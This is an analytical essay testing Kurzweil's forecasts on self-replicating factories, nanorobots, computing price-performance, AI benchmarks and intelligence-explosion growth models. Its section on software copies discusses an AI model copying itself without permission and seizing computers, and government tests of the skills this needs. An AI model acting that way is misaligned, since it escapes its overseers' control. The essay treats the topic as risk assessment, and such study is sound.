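Earlier studies of such factories had assumed at most 90% to 96% closure. A factory that makes 96% of its own parts can grow almost as fast as one that makes them all, but only while someone keeps sending it more and more of the other 4%.

Take a 100-ton factory that could double every year, and compare what happens when imports keep up with what happens when a rocket brings 4 tons a year:

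| After | Mass if imports keep up | Imports needed in that year | Mass with 4 tons a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 200 tons | 4 tons | 200 tons |
| 5 years | 3,200 tons | 64 tons | 600 tons |
| 10 years | 102,400 tons | 2,048 tons | 1,100 tons |
| 20 years | 105 million tons | 2.1 million tons | 2,100 tons |

The two factories are identical in the first year. From the second year on, the one with a fixed supply of imports gains 100 tons a year, because each imported ton completes 25 tons of factory. Its growth is linear, like that of a plant that makes cars. If that supply grew by 3% a year, the factory's growth would settle at 3% a year.

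If a factory makes a share c of its own mass and imports J tons a year, it can gain at most J/(1 − c) tons a year. Raising c from 96% to 99% quadruples the mass of factory that each imported ton can complete, and at 99.9% one imported ton completes a thousand tons. But imports still limit the factory's growth. To grow exponentially, it must either make all of its own parts or have suppliers of the missing parts that grow exponentially too.

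The missing part is most likely to be computer chips. The NASA design was meant to achieve full closure and included a 7-ton chip plant that drew about 20 kilowatts, but chips were much simpler in 1980. Today, just one of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips weighs more than the entire 100-ton seed and draws around a megawatt. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, using components from thousands of suppliers. No country produces all the equipment and chemicals that an advanced chip plant needs, so the smallest system with closure in advanced chips is a large part of the world economy, including its workers.

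A self-copying factory could run its mining robots on chips much simpler than the most advanced ones. Chips also weigh very little, so a few tons from Earth would supply many machines on the Moon. But Kurzweil wants the machines to turn matter into computers, which makes chips the main product, so importing them would defeat the purpose.

### Nanorobots

A machine that could build things atom by atom would not need most chemical elements or most of today's factory equipment to copy itself. Such a robot might be smaller than a bacterium and consist mostly of carbon. Kurzweil worries about what would happen if these robots got loose and used living things as raw material, an idea that the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler made famous as "gray goo".

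Kurzweil estimates that living matter contains about 10^45 carbon atoms and that one nanorobot needs about a million, so about 10^39 nanorobots would use up all the carbon in living things. He calculates that one robot would reach that number in 130 doublings, or about three and a half hours if each doubling takes 100 seconds.

Kurzweil's figure for carbon is far too high. Bar-On and colleagues estimate 550 billion tonnes, or about 3 × 10^40 atoms, which is less than 1/30,000 of his figure. But the error hardly changes the result, as he says of errors in his inputs. With the smaller figure, the robots need about 114 doublings instead of 130 and finish 25 minutes earlier.

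Kurzweil thinks the destruction would probably take weeks to spread around the world, because tiny robots cannot travel quickly. He adds that robots already spread thinly everywhere could finish in about ninety minutes.

The 100-second figure comes from Robert Freitas, who had co-edited the NASA report. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) estimates that the simplest robot able to copy itself would contain about 70 million atoms. It would have two arms, each able to place about a million atoms a second, so placing the atoms alone would take 35 seconds. By comparison, the fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes to divide.

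Freitas then asks what would slow the robots down. Some of his answers resemble the checks on viruses, but several apply only to machines. The robots would have to find the right elements, and existing designs contain far more sulphur than living things do. Waiting for enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower. The robots might also run out of energy before they had used all the carbon, because diamond, the intended building material, stores more energy than the same volume of wood or flesh.

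Waste heat is the tightest limit. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of robots releases about 100 megajoules. If the robots kept doubling every 100 seconds, they would soon cook the living matter they were consuming. To keep the Earth's average surface temperature below 27 °C, they would have to stop doubling at that pace when they weighed about 50 million tons, or 0.001% of the mass of living matter. They would reach that mass in less than three hours, but the 17 doublings needed to consume the rest would take about seven months. Growth becomes linear at that limit because the planet can lose only a fixed amount of extra heat each second, so the robots can build only a fixed mass of new robots each second.

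Freitas calculates that the robots would need about 20 months if they warmed the surface by only about 4 °C, roughly the warming he thought climate scientists would notice at once. If they worked faster, the planet would get hotter and people would notice sooner, so he concludes that there would be time to respond. The 20 months should probably be shorter, though. Freitas gets that figure by multiplying 100 megajoules by the whole mass of living matter, but by his own estimate only about 23% of this mass could end up as robots. Counting the heat from the robots alone cuts the time to between four and five months.

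The limit also depends on the robots using wasteful chemistry to build themselves. If they could do it with a thousandth of the energy, which Drexler thinks is possible in theory, Freitas's equations allow the last doubling to take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the oceans. Freitas replies that nobody knows how to design such a robot.

Peter McCluskey objected that robots could destroy living things without turning them all into robots. He argued that the relevant limit is the least energy needed to disable living matter, so the destruction might spread ten times faster than Freitas calculated from heat. He also doubted that detection would be the hardest part, since people have often known about a spreading danger, such as AIDS, without being able to stop it. In their 2004 book, Freitas and Merkle still consider effective countermeasures feasible, but acknowledge that developing them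 would take significant effort.

Freitas also considers robots made of rock, which bear more directly on whether machines could spread where life does not. Ordinary rock contains almost no usable energy, so the robots could not fuel themselves by digging down through the crust. On the surface they could run on sunlight. If they covered all the land and captured 30% of the light, they could build about 60,000 tons of new robots per second, and would equal the mass of all living things after about 2.6 years. By then they would have converted the top centimetre of the continents. Once the robots cover the land, sunlight, like waste heat, limits them to a fixed rate of production, so their growth is linear.

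No one has built a robot that can take in leaves or rock and produce another robot. Chemists have made molecules that help assemble copies of themselves from prepared pieces, and researchers have moved single atoms with desk-sized microscopes, but neither achievement is close to such a robot. Freitas himself thinks that a robot able to live on all kinds of living matter would take a long, deliberate effort to develop and is very unlikely to appear by accident.

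If people learn to build such robots, they can deliberately design them without closure. In a design called the broadcast architecture, the robots have a builder but no description and must receive each instruction from a central computer, so they stop copying themselves when the broadcast stops. Kurzweil supports a ban on physical replicators that carry their own instructions, with exceptions for robots that explore other planetary systems and, eventually, for those that defend against rogue replicators. He warns that a determined opponent or a machine with human-level intelligence could get around the broadcast architecture.

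### Robots that build robots

An industrial economy already reproduces itself with people's help, so self-copying does not have to wait for nanorobots. Freitas and Gilbreath expected people to do less of the work as factories automated. Once automated factories make the equipment for other automated factories, each generation should also be cheaper to build than the last. In 1982 they thought it highly unlikely that people would drop out of the process entirely in the near term, and they left open whether full automation on Earth would ever be economical. They thought the main advantage of a purely mechanical system was that it could go where workers cannot.

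By a rough calculation, an industry like this could double in size on Earth in about two and a half years. The buildings and equipment of a modern economy are worth about three times what the economy produces in a year. If machines did all the work and the whole output went into more machines and buildings, the stock would grow by a third each year, minus perhaps 5% that wears out, for a net growth rate of about 28%. Actual economies grow far more slowly, because people consume most of the output and because extra machines are of little use without workers to run them.

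In 2025 the research organisation Forethought estimated that, with today's physical technology and AI doing all the thinking, robots and their factories could copy themselves about once a year. With advanced nanotechnology, it thought this might take only days or weeks. To double in a year, equipment would have to produce a little over twice as much for its value as it does in the calculation above. This seems plausible if machines work day and night and half the present stock is housing and offices that a robot economy could do without.

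The estimate also assumes that AI can replace managers and engineers, that robots are as skilful as electricians, miners and repair crews, and that every industry in the chain expands together. If robot factories can double in a year but a new copper mine takes ten years to open, the copper supply will soon limit robot production. The calculation for the lunar factory applies here too, with copper in place of the imported parts. Supporters can answer that robots could build mines faster than people do, and that designers could replace some copper with aluminium, but neither would shorten a permit process that takes five years.

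An industry that doubled every year would still grow about a thousandfold in a decade. Growth on that scale would transform the world well before the machines ran short of rock, even if each doubling took three times as long as Forethought expects.

### Copies of software

A program needs no factory to copy itself, because the computer it runs on is already a general-purpose builder and copier. Kurzweil calls computer viruses, which first appeared decades ago, a new kind of self-replicator, and he finds their history encouraging. People at first feared that viruses would destroy the networks they spread through. Antivirus software and other defences developed alongside them, with almost no regulation, and the damage has stayed small compared with the benefits of the networks. Kurzweil expects the contest between viruses and defences never to end, and thinks the stakes will be far higher once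 software runs inside people's bodies.

Like his critics, Kurzweil cites as evidence a self-replicator that has not consumed everything. But he credits the defenders for this, and he expects them to need better and better technology to keep up.

An ordinary computer virus can run in the background on almost any computer, but each running copy of the largest AI models needs several specialised chips. Suppose a model's files take 15 minutes to send, and every computer that receives them sends them on. After 20 doublings, or five hours, there will be a million copies of the files. If each copy needs eight chips to run and the world has ten million suitable chips, only 1.25 million copies can run at once, even if nobody else is using the chips. After that, the number of running copies can grow only as fast as the supply of chips. If that supply doubles every year, the doubling time jumps from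 15 minutes to a year.

Better programs could fit more copies onto the same chips, and faster chips could run each copy more quickly. But a tenfold gain in efficiency allows only a little over three more doublings. In terms of closure, software can supply all its own instructions, but its matter and energy must come from outside.

A company that owns a model and the chips to run it can start as many copies as the chips have room for. Copying is much harder for a model that acts without permission, since it has to obtain computers and keep control of them. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of the separate skills this would require. The best models passed many of the tests and were improving quickly, but the institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of copying themselves in this way. Because the tests used simplified settings and covered each skill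 separately, passing them did not show that a model could carry out the whole sequence against real security, with people trying to stop it. Developers have released much more capable models since then, so the institute's conclusion applies only to the models of early 2025.

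## How the trends have gone since Kurzweil's forecasts

Kurzweil fitted a curve to twentieth-century machines that predicts computing power per dollar for every later year, so we can check it against chip prices. Computing power per dollar was ahead of the curve in 2008. It has kept growing exponentially since then, but much more slowly than he expected. By 2025 it was between 30 and 500 times below the curve, depending on which calculations are counted. AI has come closer to his timetable than the hardware has.

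### What 1,000 dollars buys

For 2025 the curve gives 5 × 10^16 calculations per second for 1,000 dollars, and for 2026 about 10^17. How close a real chip comes depends on how many binary digits (bits) it uses for each number. Using fewer bits makes calculations faster but less exact. *Trends in machine learning hardware*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts Nvidia's H100 chip at about 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,980 trillion with 8-bit ones. Neural networks work well with fewer bits, so AI companies use short numbers wherever they can.

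It is fair to count low-precision calculations when checking Kurzweil's forecasts, because he wrote in 2001 that his figures from 2000 onwards assume the simple calculations of a neural network, which he expected to cost at least 100 times less than ordinary ones.

The table converts prices to dollars of 2000, when a dollar bought nearly twice as much as in 2025:

| Year | Hardware | Number format | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Compared with the curve |
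|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | GeForce GTX 280 | 32-bit | 9 × 10^11 | 3 times above |
| 2022 | Radeon RX 7900 XTX | 32-bit | 9 × 10^13 | 55 times below |
| 2025 | GeForce RTX 5080 | 32-bit | 1 × 10^14 | 480 times below |
| 2025 | GeForce RTX 5080 | 8-bit | 8 × 10^14 | 60 times below |
| 2025 | GeForce RTX 5080 | 4-bit | 1.7 × 10^15 | 30 times below |
| 2025 | Average AI chip sold | 8-bit | At most 3.3 × 10^14 | 150 times below |
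| 2025 | Average AI chip sold | 4-bit | At most 6.6 × 10^14 | 75 times below |

The first two rows use a chart that Steven Ponce drew from Epoch AI's data. The RTX 5080 is a graphics card that Nvidia launched at 999 dollars, and its speeds come from Nvidia's specifications. The last two rows use Epoch AI's estimate that the chips AI companies bought at the end of 2025 delivered 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar. Bit-operations are the number of operations multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, so dividing by eight gives the most 8-bit operations a chip could do.

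All these figures make the hardware look better than it is. They are theoretical peak speeds, and they cover only a card or a chip, whereas Kurzweil plotted whole calculators and computers. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which uses the same 32-bit measure as the chart, also notes that its figures exclude electricity and cooling.

Because the curve is so steep, even a shortfall by a factor of several hundred amounts to a delay of less than a decade. In 2025, 1,000 dollars bought the computing power that the curve gives for some year between 2016 and 2020, so hardware was running four to eight years late. The delay is getting longer, because the curve now more than doubles every year while the performance of AI chips per dollar grows by about 50% a year.

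Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the capacity of a human brain, which he put at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, around 2023. At the end of 2025, that much capacity in average AI chips cost at least $57,000 with 4-bit numbers and at least $114,000 with 8-bit numbers. If prices keep falling at the pace Epoch AI found for 2023 to 2025, it will cost $1,000 (in year-2000 dollars) between 2034 and 2036, more than ten years later than he expected.

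### An ordinary exponential

Kurzweil's formula shortens the doubling time from about 14 months in 2000 to under 11 months in 2025, but measured doubling times for graphics processors have been over two years. Between the two graphics cards in Ponce's chart, 32-bit performance per dollar grew about 100-fold in fourteen years, doubling every 2.1 years. Kurzweil's formula predicts 16,000-fold growth over the same period. An older Epoch AI study found doubling times of about 2.5 years for graphics processors in general, 2.1 years for those used in machine learning and 3 years for the fastest ones.

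Performance per dollar has grown a little faster in the most recent data. In Epoch AI's figures for chip purchases from 2023 to 2025, it rose by 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years (uncertainty range 1.4 to 2.3 years). That range includes the older estimate of 2.1 years, so the difference is weak evidence of acceleration. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 was about 37 times more cost-effective than its P100 of 2016, while the curve rose about 770-fold over the same period.

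Growth has been exponential, with a doubling time of about two years. This is slower than the yearly doubling Kurzweil reported for the end of the 1990s, but growth has not levelled off as it would on an S-curve near its ceiling. His more recent description of the trend as a straight line on a logarithmic graph fits the record much better than his 2001 curve. The 16-month doubling time in the outline of his 2024 book is equivalent to growth of 68% a year, just above Epoch AI's range of 36% to 66%.

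Three years of data can mislead in either direction. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Someone fitting a curve in the summer of 2024 could have concluded that exponential growth had ended, and by the end of 2025 that it had returned to its 1990s pace.

Part of the growth also comes from computing with fewer bits per number. That source will soon run out, because engineers can halve 4 bits only twice more before they reach a single bit. The RTX 5080 handles 4-bit numbers 16 times as fast as 32-bit ones, which helps AI but falls well short of the hundredfold saving Kurzweil had hoped for. At 32 bits, cards at this price have stopped improving. The Radeon of 2022, which also cost 999 dollars, had a peak of 61 trillion operations a second, against 56 trillion for the RTX 5080.

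### Whether Kurzweil chose his data

Ilkka Tuomi, a Finnish researcher, argued in 2002 that semiconductors had not followed the steady exponential that people attributed to them, and that the common versions of Moore's law had failed for decades. Intel's first processor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and its Pentium 4, in 2000, had 42 million, so the count doubled about every two years. The popular version of the law, a doubling every 18 months, would have given the Pentium 4 about 1.5 billion transistors, 36 times as many as it had. The pace also varied, with doubling taking nearly three years between 1989 and 1993 and less than two years between 1993 and 2000.

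Kurzweil replied that the growth was exponential whatever the exact doubling time. He was right about transistors, since their number grew 18,000-fold in 29 years with a fairly regular doubling time, which linear growth cannot produce. But Tuomi's point weakens the claim of double exponential growth. The growth rate in Kurzweil's formula takes 57 years to double. An increase that slow is very hard to detect if the doubling time for transistors can swing between two and three years within a decade.

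Lanier complained that Kurzweil had picked points to suit his curves. To show how easy this is, he sketched a history of space exploration that runs from Sputnik through Apollo and the space shuttle to the failed Mars missions of the late 1990s. If that trend continued, space travel would die out. Lanier thought this extrapolation worthless, but no worse than Kurzweil's. He also imagined dinosaurs who plot their growing size and conclude that their descendants will touch the Moon.

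Kurzweil (2001) answered in *One Half of an Argument* that greater size may or may not help a dinosaur, whereas better price-performance always helps a technology. This explains why people keep trying to improve computers but does not guarantee that they will succeed. Airlines would also like faster aircraft at the same price, but their planes fly no faster today than in the 1960s.

Several technologies grew exponentially for a long time and then slowed:

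| Series | Rapid growth | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Speed record for piloted aircraft, without rockets | 204 km/h in 1913 to 3,530 km/h in 1976 | Still 3,530 km/h |
| Processor clock speed | 1 GHz in 2000 to 3.8 GHz in 2004 | About 6 GHz in 2024 |
| Largest hard disk | 0.18 terabytes in 2001 to 4 in 2011 | 36 terabytes in 2025 |
| Cost of sequencing a human genome | $95 million in 2001 to about $1,250 in 2015 | About $525 in 2022 |

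The aircraft speed record doubled about every fifteen years until 1976. At that pace it would now be about 34,000 km/h, faster than a satellite in low orbit. Kurzweil had already excluded transport, saying that his law applies to information technologies. But he had given magnetic storage and DNA sequencing as examples of yearly doubling. If disk capacity had doubled every year after 2011, the largest disk would have held about 65,000 terabytes in 2025. The cost of sequencing halved slightly faster than once a year for fourteen years, but then began to take more than five years to halve.

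So Lanier was right that the choice of trends matters, though Kurzweil may not have chosen his dishonestly. In 2001 the trends in disks, genomes and processors all looked alike, and nobody could have told from the graphs which would slow down first. Kurzweil also included a much slower trend in the same reply, estimating that programmers' productivity doubled only every six years.

### What replaced shrinking

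Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits to take over from Moore's law by 2019. In 2001 he knew of dozens of projects on three-dimensional computing, several of which had small working systems.

Kurzweil noted that shrinking transistors allowed more of them to fit on a chip and made each one faster. The gains in speed largely ended around 2005, because chips with higher clock speeds became too hot. Miniaturisation itself then slowed. In 2001 Kurzweil gave its rate as a factor of 5.6 in each dimension per decade, which implies a factor of about 60 by 2025. Over that period, the distance between neighbouring transistors on the most advanced chips fell by a factor of about seven, from roughly 320 nanometres to 48.

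Moore's law did not stop in 2019. Nvidia's P100 had 15.3 billion transistors in 2016, and one piece of silicon in its Blackwell chips had 104 billion in 2024, a doubling every 2.9 years. Nvidia joined two such pieces in one package, and counting both brings the doubling time to about 2.1 years, close to the traditional pace, but joining them does not make either piece cheaper.

Chipmakers have adopted three-dimensional designs mainly for memory. Flash manufacturers stacked 24 layers of cells in 2013 and stack more than 300 today, and the fast memory beside an AI processor is made of thinned chips stacked on top of one another. The processor itself still has essentially one layer of transistors. Carbon nanotubes, the technology Kurzweil favoured most, remain in the laboratory. In 2019 engineers at MIT built a processor from about 14,000 nanotube transistors, about half as many transistors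 as Intel put in a processor in 1978.

Growth therefore continued on ordinary silicon. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, attributes the gains to higher transistor counts, better manufacturing and designs specialised for AI. An AI chip performs thousands of simple multiplications at once, while a traditional processor works through a few long sequences of varied instructions. Engineers found ways past the limits of one method, as Kurzweil predicted, but they were not the ways he expected, and none of them restored the pace of the 1990s.

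### How fast AI has improved

The amount of computation used to train the largest AI models has grown far faster than price-performance. By common estimates, it rose four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, doubling about every five or six months. Better chips contributed a factor of only about 1.5 a year. Most of the rest came from buying more chips and running them for longer. Total computing capacity for AI has kept growing too. It grew 2.6-fold in a year, and the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, which lists its findings up to December 2026.

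Measuring what the models can do is harder, because ability has no natural unit. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many tests into one scale with no maximum, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year. The best score in that analysis is 162, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026. By November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index, but Epoch AI had changed its statistical method by then, so the newest scores may not be strictly comparable with the older ones.

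The index rises in a straight line, which can correspond to exponential growth in the length of tasks that models complete. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon that the evaluation organisation METR measures. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by the time a skilled person would need. If that relation still holds, 14 points a year means that the horizon doubles about every 4.3 months.

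METR's own figures agree fairly well with this. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave GPT-4, released in March 2023, a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5 one of 214 minutes. In March 2026, METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and measured a horizon of at least 16 hours. From GPT-4 to Mythos, the horizon doubled every 4.4 months or less.

This series is also the best evidence for faster-than-exponential growth. METR's January figures give a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, but 89 days since 2024. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. So nobody can tell from this series whether the doubling time has kept shrinking, held steady or lengthened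 since Mythos.

### Tests that run out

Scores on individual tests have a different kind of ceiling, because no model can score more than 100%. Epoch AI notes that tests tend to reach this point within one to three years. Suppose models with 140, 150 and 160 points on the ECI score 2%, 50% and 98% on a test. Each 10-point gain has raised the score by 48 percentage points, but the next can add only 2. Plotted against time, the scores form an S-curve even though the models improved steadily.

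Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, have gone from near the bottom of the scale to near the top in a little over a year. The best model solved about 5% of the problems at the launch in July 2025, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 98% on a corrected set of problems. Scores have almost no room left to rise, so they will now stay flat whether or not models keep getting better at mathematics.

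A high score does not always mean a test can no longer measure progress. OpenAI also reports 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, obtained that figure with software that includes OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports 62.7% with the standard software the foundation uses to compare companies. Scores can also still rise on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates ordinary computer programs. OpenAI reports 72.6% on that test, up from 65.7% for its previous model.

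### Forecasts that have come due

Kurzweil's 2001 essay contains several more dated predictions. Set beside the ones on hardware, they show a mixed record:

| Forecast | What happened | How far out |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers reach 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by 2010 | The fastest managed about 2.6 × 10^15 in 2010; one passed the mark in 2013 | 8 times too slow; 3 years late |
| $1,000 buys 2 × 10^16 calculations per second around 2023 | 12 to 190 times less in 2025 | Probably over 10 years late |
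| The doubling time of price-performance goes on shrinking | It lengthened to about two years | Wrong direction |
| Moore's law ends by 2019 | It slowed but continued | Too pessimistic |
| Three-dimensional circuits take over | In memory, but not in processors | Half right |
| Computers read and model documents by the 2010s | Language models did so from about 2020 | A few years late at most |

Kurzweil's most impressive forecast was about reading. In 2001 he expected people to train neural networks on documents and then let them read the world's books and journals, which is roughly how companies now build language models. But he thought reverse engineering the brain was more promising, and he expected nanobots to be scanning it from inside by 2030. No such device exists. The largest adult brain for which researchers have published a complete wiring diagram is a fruit fly's, which has about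 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

AI could arrive roughly on schedule even though computing did not get cheaper as fast as Kurzweil forecast, because nobody had to build it for 1,000 dollars. Companies spent far more instead, and they could train networks without first understanding the brain. This supports Kurzweil's conclusion more than his method, since he derived his dates from the falling price of computing.

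Kurzweil's forecast that machines will match people by 2029 has not reached its deadline. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a trial in which six models, including the top two on its index, attempted real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

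## Whether progress in computing feeds itself

The long exponential growth of computing could have come from the feedback in Kurzweil's model, in which better computers produce knowledge in proportion to their power. It could also have come from companies continually adding people, money and machines. If those inputs grow exponentially, the output can too, even when feedback is weak.

Both explanations give a straight line on a logarithmic graph, so the graph alone doesn't show which is right. They differ over what happens when the number of researchers stops growing. If the feedback is strong enough, the same number of researchers could keep doubling computing power at the same pace. Otherwise, each doubling would take longer than the last, unless machines took over the research.

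Within weeks after Kurzweil's 2005 book was published, a reader pointed out in a comment on the economics site Econlib (2005) that if research brings diminishing returns, twice as much innovation need not make productivity grow twice as fast.

### The growth exponent

One equation covers strong and weak feedback:

dW/dt = kW^a

W is the knowledge of how to build computers, and k is a constant. The exponent a measures how much existing knowledge speeds up the discovery of more. When W doubles, the speed of discovery rises by a factor of 2^a.

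If a is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. With a = 0.5, for example, W = (√W₀ + kt/2)², so in the long run W grows as the square of time. Growth is exponential if a is 1, and W reaches infinity at a finite time if a is above 1. With a = 2, for example, W = W₀/(1 − kW₀t), which reaches infinity at t = 1/(kW₀).

In every case, each doubling takes 2^(1−a) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes two years, the rest go like this:

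| a | The tenth doubling takes | Ten doublings take | Twenty doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 years | 2,046 years | 2.1 million years |
| 0.5 | 45 years | 150 years | 4,900 years |
| 0.9 | 3.7 years | 28 years | 84 years |
| 1 | 2 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| 1.1 | 1.1 years | 15 years | 22 years |
| 1.5 | 32 days | 6.6 years | 6.8 years |

Kurzweil chose a = 1 and added growing expenditure, which shortens the doubling time. His main objection to values above 1 is that finite matter and energy cannot hold infinite knowledge. That objection would also rule out ordinary exponential growth, which eventually outgrows any finite stock of matter. A formula with a above 1 could still describe growth well for decades before a physical limit stopped it.

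In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, Kurzweil calls his basic model conservative because it ignores the way innovations multiply one another's effects. But the model also ignores the possibility that innovations become harder to find, which would push *a* below 1.

An exponent of exactly 1 would also be a remarkable coincidence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sorts growth into the same three cases and calls the exponential one a "knife-edge". With constant research effort and a = 0.9, the doubling time would have stretched from two years to more than seven by the twentieth doubling. But if research effort grows by n% a year, W settles into exponential growth of n/(1 − a)% a year for any a below 1. The steadiness that Kurzweil takes as evidence of feedback is therefore easier to explain by a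 steadily growing industry.

### What each doubling costs

Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of chips every two years had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. If a were 1, this ratio would stay constant, because a fixed number of researchers could sustain a fixed rate of growth. They took the growth rate to be a steady 35% a year, a doubling every two years. To count the researchers, they added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, using patents to estimate how much of it concerned chips. They then divided the chip research spending by the average income of college-educated men to get the number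 of researchers it could have hired.

Research effort on chips rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while chip density kept growing at the same rate, so research productivity fell 18-fold, halving about every ten years. The narrowest count of the whole industry's research spending gives an eightfold fall. Counting only Intel and AMD gives a 352-fold fall, mostly because Intel was so small in 1971, when it did 0.4% of the industry's research.

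Chip density doubled about 21 or 22 times in those 43 years, so the 18-fold figure means each doubling took about 14% more effort than the one before, which makes a about 0.8. (The eightfold figure would make it 0.86.) With the research budget of 1971, the next doubling after those 43 years would have taken about 36 years.

Kurzweil could answer that research gets harder within a paradigm but becomes easy again when a new one begins. Bloom and colleagues consider the same possibility for the whole economy, where steam power gave way to electricity and later to semiconductors. If new fields made up for exhausted ones, overall research productivity would hold steady. They estimate that it has fallen 41-fold in the United States since the 1930s, while research effort has risen 23-fold. *Infinite Growth* (2022) restates this result as a need to double research effort every 13 years to keep the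 economy growing at the same pace. It also maintains that the supply of new ideas is infinite, which is compatible with each idea requiring more research than the last.

Productivity can rise before it falls. Bloom and colleagues found that in cancer research it rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people per clinical trial to just over one by 2006. So *a* can be above 1 for a while in a young field, and a value measured in one decade may not hold in the next.

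*Below the Surface* (2026) cautions that, in the figures for chips, the rising cost of research is hard to separate from the approach of a physical limit. Manufacturing costs rose steeply as transistors shrank, and transistors are now approaching the size of atoms.

### When machines do the research

Computers already helped engineers design chips throughout the years that Bloom and colleagues studied, and design software was Kurzweil's own example of feedback. Measured research productivity fell 18-fold even with any help from this software. So while computers only assisted human engineers, the feedback was weaker than Kurzweil assumed.

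This does not refute a loop in which machines replace the engineers. The value 0.8 describes how chips would improve with constant research effort. Writing R for the effort gives:

dW/dt = kRW^0.8

Suppose that machines supply the effort and that it grows with computing power as R = W^s. The exponent of the whole loop is then:

a = 0.8 + s

Growth is faster than exponential if s is more than 0.2. Each doubling makes the next one 14% harder, so successive doublings take less time if each also adds more than 14% to the research effort. If each doubling lets the same budget run twice as many machine researchers, s is 1 and a is 1.8, and a process whose first doubling took two years would reach infinity in less than five.

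So the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find is compatible with an intelligence explosion. But the calculation assumes that twice the computing power gives twice the research. Engineers also have to build factories and test chips, and faster thinking would speed up these steps less. The outcome depends on s, and we can't determine its value for machines from the history of human research.

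### The complexity brake

In October 2011, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review. They argued that faster hardware would not be enough, because a machine with human abilities would need software based on a detailed scientific understanding of the mind. Such understanding gets harder to extend as it grows, because each discovery about a natural system reveals more special cases, which require more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake" and did not expect the Singularity by 2045. In terms of the equation, they thought that *a* was below 1 for the science of the mind.

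Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen cited only the 2001 essay and appeared not to have read his 2005 book. He repeated his argument that the genome is too small to specify a brain of unlimited complexity. He also denied that software lags behind hardware, citing a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about one minute in 2003. Of this 43-million-fold improvement, a factor of about 1,000 came from faster processors and a factor of about 43,000 from better algorithms.

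The example shows that software can improve exponentially for fifteen years. It does not answer the objection, because it leaves out how many mathematicians worked on the problem and whether each gain took more work than the last. Progress on one well-studied problem is also weak evidence about programs that think.

Allen and Greaves were wrong to expect machine intelligence to depend on brain science, since slow progress there did not hold back language models. Their more general idea, the complexity brake, has held up better. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* applies it to current AI and predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential. It argues that adding computing power and AI agents to a problem produces more repetition and waste. That would make s small, since a thousand copies of one model may produce much the same ideas.

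### Thorstad's case against an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that nobody has given enough evidence for the growth that such an intelligence explosion requires, and that a claim this extraordinary needs more than a few suggestive considerations to support it.

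Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easy fish go first, and the later ones take hours or days. He cites Bloom and colleagues on chips, and also the fall in new drugs per billion dollars of research, from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He argues that better researchers would not solve this, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves and machines would face it too.

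That is true, but it only determines how quickly advances in computing become harder to find. Total progress also depends on how much research is done. If each advance made more research possible, progress could grow even as new advances became harder to find. This is how progress in computing is supposed to feed itself.

Thorstad is more effective against Chalmers, who cited Turing as evidence that each gain in intelligence would lead to a larger one. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the early years of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer.

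Thorstad also criticises a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a machine's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort applied to it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Bostrom supposes that this difficulty is inversely proportional to the machine's intelligence, which gives the case a = 2 once machines supply most of the effort. He cites Moore's law in support, assuming that computers doubled in capacity with roughly constant effort. Thorstad points out that the effort rose 18-fold and concludes that chips became harder to improve.

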